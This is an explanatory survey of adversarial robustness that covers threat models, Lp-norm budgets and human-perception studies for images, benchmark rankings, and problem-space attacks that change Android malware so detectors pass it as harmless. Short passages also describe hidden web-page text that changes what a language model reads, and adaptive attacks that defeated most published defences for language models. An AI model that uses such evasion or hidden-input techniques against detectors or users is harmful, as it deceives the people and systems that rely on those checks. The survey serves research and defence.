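# Adversarial robustness beyond images: threat models for programs, records, web pages, code and documents

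## Adversarial inputs and threat models

An adversarial input, also called an adversarial example, is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err. Examples include a spam email that misspells the words a filter looks for, and the face of a person wearing a wig to pass a face check under a false name. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, made deepfakes or used pictures and videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently.

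Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt the broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because what matters to them is that an adversary supplied the input. Many researchers use a narrower definition, in which an adversarial example is a small alteration of an input that the model had handled correctly. This definition comes from work on images. Researchers had shown by 2004 that attackers could defeat the linear models then common in spam filters, but the field grew rapidly after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that an alteration too small for a person to notice could change a deep neural network's answer. Since then, image researchers have mostly limited the attacker by capping the Lp norm of the alteration, a measure of how far the pixel values move. People who write malicious programs or phishing pages don't edit pixel values,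 so researchers have to work out separately what limits apply to them.

### The parts of a threat model

Whether a model is robust depends on which attacker one has in mind. A threat model is a statement of that attacker's goal, knowledge and allowed changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence itself, on the grounds that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. (An attacker who may rewrite the model's weights beats everything.)

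An attack is untargeted if any error will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Often only one direction of error helps the attacker. A malware writer wants the detector to pass a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing when it flags a harmless one. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if the attacker can get what they want more easily without causing a labelling error, a threat model based on labelling errors probably misses something about the system's security.

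A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its insides but can usually submit inputs and see the answers. Other attackers fall in between and might know, for example, the model's design but not its parameters. Black-box access limits an attacker less than the name suggests. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use them against the real target. Some attackers need no such method. Gilmer and colleagues collected cases from Twitter in which people, apparently with no special expertise in machine learning, had fooled "Not Hotdog", a popular phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog.

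Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume an attacker who knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the design is public and only a small secret, such as a key, stays private. The secret has to be easy to replace, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system.

A threat model also limits the changes an attacker is allowed to make, and this limit is called the attacker's budget. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for such limits in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Some limits reflect the setting, since pixel values have a fixed range and an attack may have to go undetected. Others make the test informative, because an attacker with no limits can typically get past any defence.

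With a budget in hand, one can write down what robustness means. Let f be the model, x an input, C(x) the set of inputs that the attacker may submit in place of x, and d a measure of how far two outputs differ. Schwinn and colleagues define the worst case as

δ*(x) = the maximum of d(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ in C(x).

For a classifier, d can be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not. Taking the maximum distinguishes this from ordinary testing. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately. Computing the maximum exactly is usually intractable, so researchers have to approximate it.

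Language models fit the formula badly. Researchers often set no limit on what the attacker may type, and because the output is open-ended text, people can disagree about whether an attack has succeeded.

### Five sets of allowed changes

The formula also assumes that the attacker starts from a given x. Gilmer and colleagues instead sort attackers into five sets, according to what the attackers may submit and whether they start from a given input.

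The tightest restriction on an attacker is the *indistinguishable perturbation*. The attacker receives an input they did not choose and must alter it so slightly that a person could not tell the altered version from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would face this restriction and found no compelling example. Licence plates come close, since a driver might want a plate that a traffic camera misreads but that looks normal to a police officer. However, people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone ticketed by mistake can challenge the ticket, so a misreading would gain the driver little. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph, or simulated mud, would work better and would also defeat a human reviewer.

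With a *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker again starts from a given input but may change it as much as they like, provided the content survives. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that matches streams against copyrighted video. The stream must still show that match, but the pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will tolerate these changes.

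The other three sets have no given starting point. A *non-suspicious input* can be anything that a person would take for a real input. Suppose that several people are banned from a building. Cameras compare faces with a list of the banned people, and guards watch for odd behaviour but don't know the banned faces. Any one of the group may try to get in, in any disguise that still looks like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. The guards don't care how much the disguise changes the person's face, because they never saw it undisguised.

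A *content-constrained input* must carry some payload, but the attacker can otherwise build it from scratch. Spam is a familiar example, since any message will do if it delivers the advertisement and passes the filter. Unlike the pirate, who has to stream a particular boxing match, the spammer can discard a message and write another. Gilmer and colleagues also include malicious software in this category, because the attacker may write any program that does the intended damage.

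The last type is the *unconstrained input*. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera, because nobody else is watching and the object doesn't need to serve any other purpose. The thief still has to build the object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical limits separately.

The set of inputs available to an attacker depends more on circumstances than on the type of data. If guards watch a building's entrance, a disguise meant to fool the cameras must also avoid making the guards suspicious. Without guards, the disguise is an unconstrained input, even if the cameras and the model are the same.

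### Human view and machine view

A person and a model both get a photograph's pixels, so treating the photograph as a single input does little harm. Most other objects reach them by different routes. A parser breaks the object into its parts, and a procedure called a feature map turns it into the list of numbers the model computes on. The person sees the object as a renderer draws it on a screen. The machine view is what the parser or extractor passes to the model, and the human view is what the person sees. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, defines the human view as what a particular application displays by default, because two office programs may show the same file differently.

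A small web page is enough to show the split:

```html
<body>
  <h1>Mill Lane Bakery</h1>
  <p>Open from eight until two.</p>
  <p style="display: none">Closed on public holidays.</p>
</body>
```

Mozilla's *Populating the page*, a guide for web developers, describes how a browser displays such a file. The browser parses the markup into a tree of elements and the style rules into a second tree. It combines the two into a render tree, which leaves out any element styled "display: none", then works out where each remaining element goes and paints the result. The line about public holidays therefore stays in the tree of elements but never appears on the screen. Software can read the page's text through two properties, which Mozilla's *Node* reference page warns developers not to confuse. The textContent property returns all the text, including the hidden line, while innerText takes the styling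 into account and omits that line.

If a model receives the textContent of this page, anyone who can edit the file can replace the hidden sentence and change the model's input without changing what the visitor sees. If "display: none" is moved from the third line to the second, the visitor sees the bakery's holiday notice but no opening hours, while textContent returns the same string as before. A feature map that records styles would reflect that edit, and a model that works from screenshots would receive roughly what the visitor sees. Which edits are invisible, and to whom, therefore depends as much on the software that turns the page into the model's input as on the model itself.

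According to *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026), attacks on phishing detectors typically change the markup patterns that the model relies on while keeping the page's look and function. But a mismatch between a page's markup and its appearance doesn't prove an attack. *Visual-Aware Representation of Web Pages for Machine Learning Applications* (2026) describes mismatches between element tree and visual layout as common across the web. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF format deliberately keeps drawing and text extraction independent to support search and accessibility, and that its standard never required the two to agree.

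People hardly ever look at some objects, such as compiled programs. A compiled program must instead behave correctly when a processor runs it. In these cases too, the attacker edits the object rather than the list of numbers that represents it to the model, although, as Carlini and colleagues observe, research on adversarial examples often assumes direct access to those numbers. A change that looks easy to make in the numbers may not correspond to any working program.

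### Defences and how researchers test them

*Adversarial training* means training a model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels so that it resists similar attacks. NIST counts it among the few approaches that have proved resilient, but it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and generating attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to the attack it trained on, so testing it with that same attack is likely to overstate its robustness.

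A *certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer on a given input. Randomized smoothing, for instance, adds random noise to the input and takes the model's most likely answer under that noise, which guarantees that changes up to a certain size won't alter the answer. A certificate applies only to the inputs checked, and it gives no guarantee against an attacker who makes changes outside the budget.

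In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to beat it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks on 12 defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

The worst case δ*(x) shows why those original reports were wrong. For a classifier, a successful attack within the budget proves that the value is 1, and a certificate proves that it is 0. A failed attack proves neither, because a better one may exist. Some defences stop an attack algorithm only by making its gradients, the slopes it uses to choose how to alter the input, unreliable. The damaging inputs still exist. The order of play also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker has to commit first, the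 defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. A defender who publishes first has to withstand any attack designed afterwards.

### Four questions for any kind of input

Gilmer's five sets are broad. Defining a threat model for a particular kind of object requires answering four narrower questions, which the pirated boxing match helps illustrate.

1. What can the attacker change? The pirate controls every frame of the stream but has no hand in the matching software or its database. Other attackers control much less, perhaps one field in a record.
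2. What must survive the change? This is the preserved function, whatever the object must still do or mean for the attack to be worth making. Here the match has to remain watchable.
3. Who or what might notice? The viewers notice the cropping at once and do not care, so the pirate worries about the matching software and about anyone who checks streams for the rights holder. With the bakery's hidden sentence it is the other way round: a visitor has no chance of noticing, but a program that compares the two views could.
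4. In what unit should one measure the change? A slight crop alters nearly every pixel value, so a pixel norm would score it as an enormous change, while a viewer would call it trivial. For other objects a count of edits, a sum of money or an area of the screen may come closer to what actually limits the attacker.

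## Images: where the Lp budget came from and what it measures

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Much of the research on adversarial images uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, which makes 3,072 numbers, and researchers usually scale them to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker alters a photograph, subtracting the original numbers from the new ones leaves a list of changes, written δ. An Lp norm boils that list down to one number, the size of the change. For any p above zero it is

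‖δ‖p = (|δ1|^p + |δ2|^p + … + |δn|^p)^(1/p).

Most work on images uses one of these:

- L0 counts the entries of δ that are not zero. It limits how many values the attacker touches but not how far each one moves. (The formula does not cover p = 0, so researchers define this case separately.)
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, the value that the formula approaches as p grows. The attacker may alter every number in the image, but none by more than the limit.

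Researchers write the limit as ε (epsilon). The attacker may submit any image x + δ where the norm of δ is at most ε.

### From a surprising result to a training method

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a network had classified correctly and searched for the smallest change δ, measured in L2, that would produce a chosen wrong answer. A small change makes a good demonstration because nobody can blame the error on the picture, but it doesn't follow that a criminal would choose one.

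In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy switched to L-infinity and showed that an attacker can often succeed in a single step. The step follows from the limit itself, by an argument that Zhao (2026) sets out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Let g be its gradient, a list of 3,072 slopes that give how fast the loss rises as each value in the image rises. For a small change,

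L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g1δ1 + g2δ2 + … + gnδn.

An L-infinity limit allows each δi to lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can make each term as large as possible on its own. Where the slope is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gi| to the loss. The best change overall is therefore

δ = ε × sign(g),

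and it raises the loss by about ε(|g1| + |g2| + … + |gn|). This is the fast gradient sign method. Under an L2 limit the attacker can't treat the entries separately, because a large change to one leaves less budget for the rest. The best step then points along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

The sum helps explain how changes too small to see can have such a large effect. If ε is 8/255 and the slopes average 0.01 in size, each value adds only about 0.0003 to the loss, but 3,072 of them together add about 0.96. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, so a rise of 0.96 cuts that probability to about 38% of what it was.

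Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner looked for smaller changes than a single step can find. Their 2017 attacks combined the size of δ and the success of the attack in one objective, then adjusted the weight between the two to find a small change that worked. They built versions for L0, L2 and L-infinity. By Gilmer and colleagues' count, three papers by Carlini and Wagner, one with Anish Athalye, used better attacks to show that 18 proposed defences were less robust than reported.

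Also in 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the attacker part of the training objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(fθ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. The part inside the brackets is the attacker's search for the worst change to each training image, and the part outside adjusts the parameters so that even that change does little harm. Madry and colleagues approximated the attacker's search with projected gradient descent, which repeats the sign step. The attack starts from a random δ within the limit, takes a small step, moves the result back into the allowed set if it is outside (the projection), and repeats. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, take ten steps of 2/255 for each training image and put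 the computation for a training iteration at nine times the ordinary amount.

### Why researchers kept the norm

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that the Lp norm is easy to evaluate, does not depend on the task and allows efficient projection. Under L-infinity, projecting means clipping any change larger than ε, and under L2 it means scaling the whole list of changes down to length ε if it is longer. The L2 norm also has a gradient, so an attacker can include it in an objective and follow the gradient, as Carlini and Wagner did. L0 has no useful gradient because it is a count and changes only in whole steps. Distances that follow human vision more closely are harder to work with. When Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) built attacks around such a distance in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, they had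 to approximate both the best step and the projection.

Anyone can also reproduce a threat model that consists of a norm and a number. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences at fixed perturbation limits. The limits are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Laboratories can therefore compare results without coordinating, which is seldom possible for attacks on language models.

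These are good reasons for a researcher to like the norm, but they have nothing to do with attackers or human perception. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, measured attacks with pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that these norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

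### What a budget of 8/255 allows

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by eight of those steps. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move the full distance, the L2 size of the change is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

The L-infinity limit caps the L2 size of a change. The benchmark's L2 limit of 0.5 is lower than that cap, but it lets the attacker put the entire change into a single value and move it halfway across its range.

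If an image of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel and the pattern continues at the edge, every black column becomes white and every white column becomes black. All 3,072 values change by 1, so the L2 size of the change is about 55.4. A person would barely notice, because both images show the same fine stripes. For comparison, the table includes replacing the stripes with a flat mid-grey.

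| Change to an image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value moves by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Flat grey replaces the stripes | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.5 |
| The stripes shift by one pixel | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1 |

The stripes and their shifted copy are as far apart as two images of this size can be in each of the three norms, so a budget large enough to include the shift would include every possible image. Erasing the picture is half as large a change in L2. The stripes are an extreme case, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that for most images a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person and large in any Lp norm. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the same observation about slight rotations.

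Norms also err in the opposite direction, rating some changes as small even though they alter what an image shows. Borji's examples include removing a few important edges. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found changes to handwritten digits that stayed within norm limits of the kind researchers use but altered which digit people saw. Models trained for stability still gave the old answer. The usual score counts this as resisting an attack, although the answer is now wrong.

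Choosing a better ε does not help. Muthukumar and colleagues show this by altering a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255. After added noise, motion blur or a shift in colour saturation, the photograph still shows a rose hip, but the fourth alteration turns it into something else. Any ε large enough to allow the first three alterations also allows the fourth.

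### What people notice

Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter tested the norms on people in 2018. As Sen and colleagues describe the study, participants categorised thumbnails from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that had been altered by the same amount in L0, L2 or L-infinity. People could put two equally altered versions of one thumbnail into different categories, so equal norms don't guarantee equal effects on what people see. The test was limited because it relied on people miscategorising low-resolution pictures. In a picture of normal size, people notice a change well before it makes them call the object something else.

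Sen and colleagues measured that earlier point, which psychologists call the just-noticeable difference. They applied ten kinds of change to photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. Two came from standard attacks (the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent), and the researchers designed the other eight, which ranged from altering one colour value to altering all of them. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change and submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different from the original. The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon's crowdworking site and kept the 42 who passed every attention check.

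The just-noticeable versions of a photograph lay at different distances from it under both L-infinity and L2, so neither norm matched human perception. In the cat photograph, the median participant noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels when each value had moved by 12 steps out of 255, but a change to a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels only at 35 steps. An L-infinity limit allows the same change per value in both areas. In the macaw photograph, the median just-noticeable change had an L2 norm of about 1,049 when projected gradient descent produced it and about 4,402 when every value changed by the same amount (both on the 0 to 255 scale).

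To test every p at once, Sen and colleagues compared two changes that each altered 288 red values in the cat photograph. If the values all move by the same amount, the two changes have equal size in every Lp norm, so people should notice them at the same strength if one of these norms matches perception. The median participant needed a shift of 62 steps to notice the change when the values were scattered at random, but only 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. No choice of p can account for this difference, because Lp norms ignore where in the picture a change falls.

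Of the measures compared, the pixel 3-norm varied least across the just-noticeable pictures, though it still varied a good deal. The study used only three photographs, and participants saw the original first and could go back to it. Someone who checks images for a living may have no original to compare, and would presumably miss more changes.

Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with a distance computed by a neural network. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes both pictures through an image classifier, collects the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) from each layer, normalises them and takes the L2 distance between the two sets. It is therefore still a norm, but on activations instead of pixels. To test whether LPIPS matches human perception, the researchers showed people one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and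 then a second picture, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. When the pictures were identical, people called them different 4.1% of the time. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed it. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched people's answers better than pixel L2 did.

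The 0.94 figure compares averages for whole attacks, so it is weaker evidence about any single picture. It also seems to conflict with Sen and colleagues, who found that a network-based distance fitted worse than pixel norms. They used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network that their two attacks had targeted. An attack works by pushing a network's internal numbers a long way, so a distance read from that same network will probably exaggerate the change. Laidlaw and colleagues got their best match from a different, older network, AlexNet. The choice of network matters to anyone hoping to replace the pixel norm, because an attacker can also target the measuring network. Muthukumar and colleagues note that researchers have found adversarial attacks on all such neural distances.

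### What robust accuracy measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a fixed budget. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a score of 70% at 8/255 means the attack failed on 7,000 of them. The score is an average over ordinary images, with the attack searching for the worst allowed change to each one. Researchers usually run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. An attack can miss a change that would fool the model, so the reported figure is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

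Averaging over images is appropriate when the attacker cannot choose the starting image. An attacker who can choose needs only one of the 3,000 images on which the model fails. Muthukumar and colleagues add that robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness, because it compares every answer with the label of the original image. If the attack has turned a horse into something else, a model that correctly labels the new image is marked wrong.

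Bartoldson and colleagues found that this happens often enough to matter. They trained a model that reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about three points above the previous best, and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. They also trained many models of different sizes, on different amounts and qualities of data, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, however much computing power goes into training. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

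To find out why there is a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had got wrong. Three members of the research team classified each image and rated their confidence as low or high, and GPT-4 also classified the images. The people were right on about 64% of the images on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. The people's accuracy averaged 25% lower than on the unaltered versions of the same images, so poor picture quality alone does not explain their errors.

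The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one confident rater, gave it the original label. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clear. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the model, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of a different class. If people correctly labelled every image that the model did, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling predicted from the curves. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

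The panel was small and not very independent, with three raters from the team that built the model, so the exact figures could easily change. The human estimate also isn't a worst case, because the attack targeted the model, not people. But the main finding doesn't depend on exact figures. A perturbation of 8/255, which researchers commonly describe as imperceptible, invalidated the original label on roughly 7% of the test images. The problem may also grow as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on networks trained to be robust mislead people more easily than attacks on other networks.

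### Benchmark results and rankings

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary image classifiers. The leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 entries with a limit of 8/255 run up to 2024. They average 53.44% under attack and 87.49% on unaltered images. The most robust of them scores 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% on unaltered images for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, with the tighter limit of 4/255, 30 models average 46.69% under attack and 73.12% on unaltered images, where the best ordinary classifier scores 91.0%.

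Part of the accuracy gap on unaltered images exists because robustness researchers often use older network designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy shrank from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 17.9 to 8.5 on ImageNet. That is still a large loss for a system whose inputs are mostly unaltered.

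A leaderboard's ranking is also less informative if it holds only at the chosen budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences again at a range of budgets. Under L2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some reshuffling is inevitable, because at a budget close to zero the defences are ranked by ordinary accuracy. Under L-infinity, they saw only one pair of defences swap places above the benchmark's budget, which suggests that most of the movement under that norm happens below it.

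Changing the norm matters more. One CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity attacks scored 66.5% under L-infinity at a limit of 8/255. Under L1, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, it scored 9.1% at the reference limit of 12. Another model, trained against L1 attacks, scored 52.0% under L1 and 35.5% under L-infinity. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the norm.

Scionis and colleagues propose scoring the whole curve of accuracy against budget. They compare the area under it with the area for the best result that any defence in the pool achieves on each image. This avoids having to choose ε within a norm, but they still compute a separate ranking for each norm, and the scores depend on which defences and attacks are in the pool.

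### Does resisting small changes matter?

Gilmer and colleagues inferred a common set of rules from the evaluations in more than fifty papers on defences. Under these rules, the attacker receives an image drawn at random and may add any perturbation δ within an Lp limit. They found no real attacker whose changes must be indistinguishable, so they object that nobody seems to face these rules in practice. They accept that a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can make a crude one or start from a different image.

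Papers often motivate their work with a stop sign that someone has altered slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a person who wanted to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. That takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works at any angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to handle a missing sign anyway. In earlier work, Sharif and colleagues made spectacles that cause a face recognition system to mistake the wearer for someone else. If a guard stands at the checkpoint, the attacker would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool both the guard and the software. Borji argues similarly that a system that checks millions of faces can't have a person looking at each one, so its designers have no reason to assume that attackers will keep their changes invisible.

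Defenders of the norm can reply that resisting small changes is necessary for robustness, even if it isn't sufficient. Borji proposes that a robust model should give the right answer after any change that leaves the true label the same, including rotations, blur and changes of lighting. Most small-norm changes to a photograph belong to this set. Laidlaw and colleagues also describe the usual Lp sets as lying almost entirely inside the set of changes that people can't perceive. A model that fails on part of a set isn't robust over the whole set, and the norm offers an easy way to find such failures. This argument holds even if no attacker prefers small changes.

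In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, training a model against L-infinity attacks did little to protect it from other kinds of attack. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the model scored 55.7% against L-infinity attacks but 4.6% against attacks that slightly bend the image. It classified only 0.5% of images correctly under all five kinds of attack tested. A model trained against changes limited by LPIPS distance scored 32.5% on that combined test, without having trained on any of the five.

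Robustness to small changes isn't always necessary. For the 727 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, a classifier doesn't need to keep its original answer, and doing so would often be a mistake. Training for small changes can also reduce accuracy that a defender needs elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists imperceptible changes but reads ordinary signs less well, and Bunzel's figures suggest that this trade-off is common.

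A defence can even improve against the larger set while getting worse against the smaller one. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues compared standard L-infinity training with the version of their method that did best across several kinds of attack. Their method raised accuracy on the combined test from 1.0% to 27.8%, but accuracy against L-infinity attacks alone fell from 49.0% to 28.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 86.8% to 71.6%. An L-infinity leaderboard at 8/255 would rank the more broadly robust model well below the other.

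So the reply justifies the norm as a test that can expose a fault. It gives much less support to ranking defences by their score on that test, and none to calling the top-ranked defence secure. It also relies on the fact that any list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 is a picture, so an attacker who can send image files can submit every small change that the norm allows, apart from rounding. A malware author is more restricted, because the changed program must still run.

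## Malicious apps and programs: changes that must keep the code working

Many of the lists of numbers a malware detector could receive don't correspond to any program. For example, DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, examines an app's files without running them and records which permissions the app requests, which web addresses appear in its code, which screens and background services it has, and so on. Each item is a feature, set to 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it doesn't. A linear model adds up the weights of the features present, plus a constant, and labels the app malicious if the total is above zero.

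Early attacks on detectors of this kind only flipped a few entries in the list. Researchers counted a success when the label changed, without building an app. A malware author needs a realizable attack, one that produces a working app and preserves its harmful behavior, such as stealing banking passwords.

### Why a feature vector may match no program

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe this difficulty in general terms in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space Z is the set of real objects, here all Android apps, and the feature space X is the set of lists of numbers that the model computes on. The feature map φ turns an app z into its feature vector, x = φ(z). An attack in feature space finds a change δ that makes the model mislabel x + δ. To use it, the attacker has to work backwards from x + δ to an app.

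That is hard because φ is not invertible. Many apps can share a vector, because DREBIN records that an app requests a permission but not everything the code does with it. Other vectors correspond to no app. For example, if a detector has one feature for a particular web address and another for whether the app contains any web address, no app can have the first feature without the second.

φ isn't differentiable either. With a differentiable map, a tiny change to the object causes a tiny, predictable change in the features, so an attacker can follow the slopes from the model's score back to the object. This is how attacks on images reach the pixels, even though the features inside a neural network don't determine a unique picture. Nobody can add 1% of a permission to an app. An attacker therefore has to search, either by trying changes to the app and keeping those that help, or by using the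 gradient to pick desirable features and then looking for code that supplies them.

### Four constraints in place of a norm

Pierazzi and colleagues name four things that anyone designing such an attack should specify.

- *Available transformations* (𝒯) are the edits the attacker can make automatically. An attacker may, for example, be able to add code but not remove any.
- *Preserved semantics* (Υ) is what this report calls preserved function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on a set of tests that the original and the altered program must both satisfy.
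- *Plausibility* (Π) means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judges.
- *Robustness to preprocessing* (Λ) means that the change survives any cleaning that happens before the model sees the object, such as software that strips out code the program can never reach.

Together they define an optimisation problem. Let T be a sequence of edits, and let f be a score that is negative when the model gives the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

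the T in 𝒯 that minimises f(φ(T(z))),

subject to

- z and T(z) behaving alike in every test in Υ,
- T(z) passing every plausibility check in Π,
- A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A in Λ.

The attack succeeds if the score falls below zero. There is no ε, so the attacker may change the app by any amount, provided the result satisfies the constraints.

### Side-effect features

A piece of code rarely switches on just one feature. Suppose a malicious app has a score of +0.7, and the attacker wants to add a settings screen that is common in harmless apps and has a weight of −0.9. In feature space, this lowers the score to −0.2, which is enough for the app to pass as harmless. But the code for the screen also reads the phone's identifier, a feature with a weight of +0.4, and contains a web address with a weight of −0.1.

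| Step | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original app | | +0.7 |
| Settings screen (wanted) | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Call that reads the identifier (side effect) | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Web address (side effect) | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The finished app still scores as malicious. With the three features in the table's order, the wanted change is δ = (1, 0, 0) and the side-effect vector is η = (0, 1, 1), so the finished app's features are x + δ + η. The side effects also depend on the app that receives the code. If the app already reads the phone's identifier, that feature is already 1, and adding the same settings screen lowers the score to −0.3.

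Pierazzi and colleagues argue that an attacker generally can't compute η exactly in advance, because no formula describes everything a program needs to keep working. Side effects can push the score up or down, but not below the lowest value that an unrestricted search of the feature space would find.

### When an attack on the features implies a real one

Γ denotes the four constraints together, and Ω denotes the limits they place on changes to the features. Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about how the two spaces are related.

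The necessary condition is that a feature-space attack exists:

there is a δ satisfying Ω with f(x + δ) < 0.

This is because any working attack produces an app whose feature vector differs from x by a successful δ. Because Ω follows from Γ, this δ also satisfies Ω.

To get a sufficient condition, add that the attacker can produce every allowed change exactly:

for every δ satisfying Ω, there is a T such that T(z) satisfies Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

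Images meet this condition because an attacker can set any pixel value without changing the others, so η is zero. Image researchers can therefore treat the list of numbers as the object itself. Apps usually don't meet the condition, so a successful δ may not correspond to any app.

The necessary condition helps defenders because a proof that no feature-space attack exists also rules out every real attack. But the proof has to cover every feature change that a real edit can cause, including side effects. In 2017 Kathrin Grosse and colleagues limited their attacks on Android detectors to 20 changed features. A guarantee with that limit would not apply to an attacker who adds a large block of code and changes 30 features, most of them unintentionally.

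### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack to meet all four constraints, assuming the attacker knew everything about the detector. They tested it on 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. An app counted as harmless if none of the dozens of antivirus products used by VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flagged it, and as malicious if at least four did.

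The two targets were DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that Ambra Demontis and colleagues designed. Sec-SVM caps the size of each weight so that no single feature counts for much, which means an attacker has to change more features.

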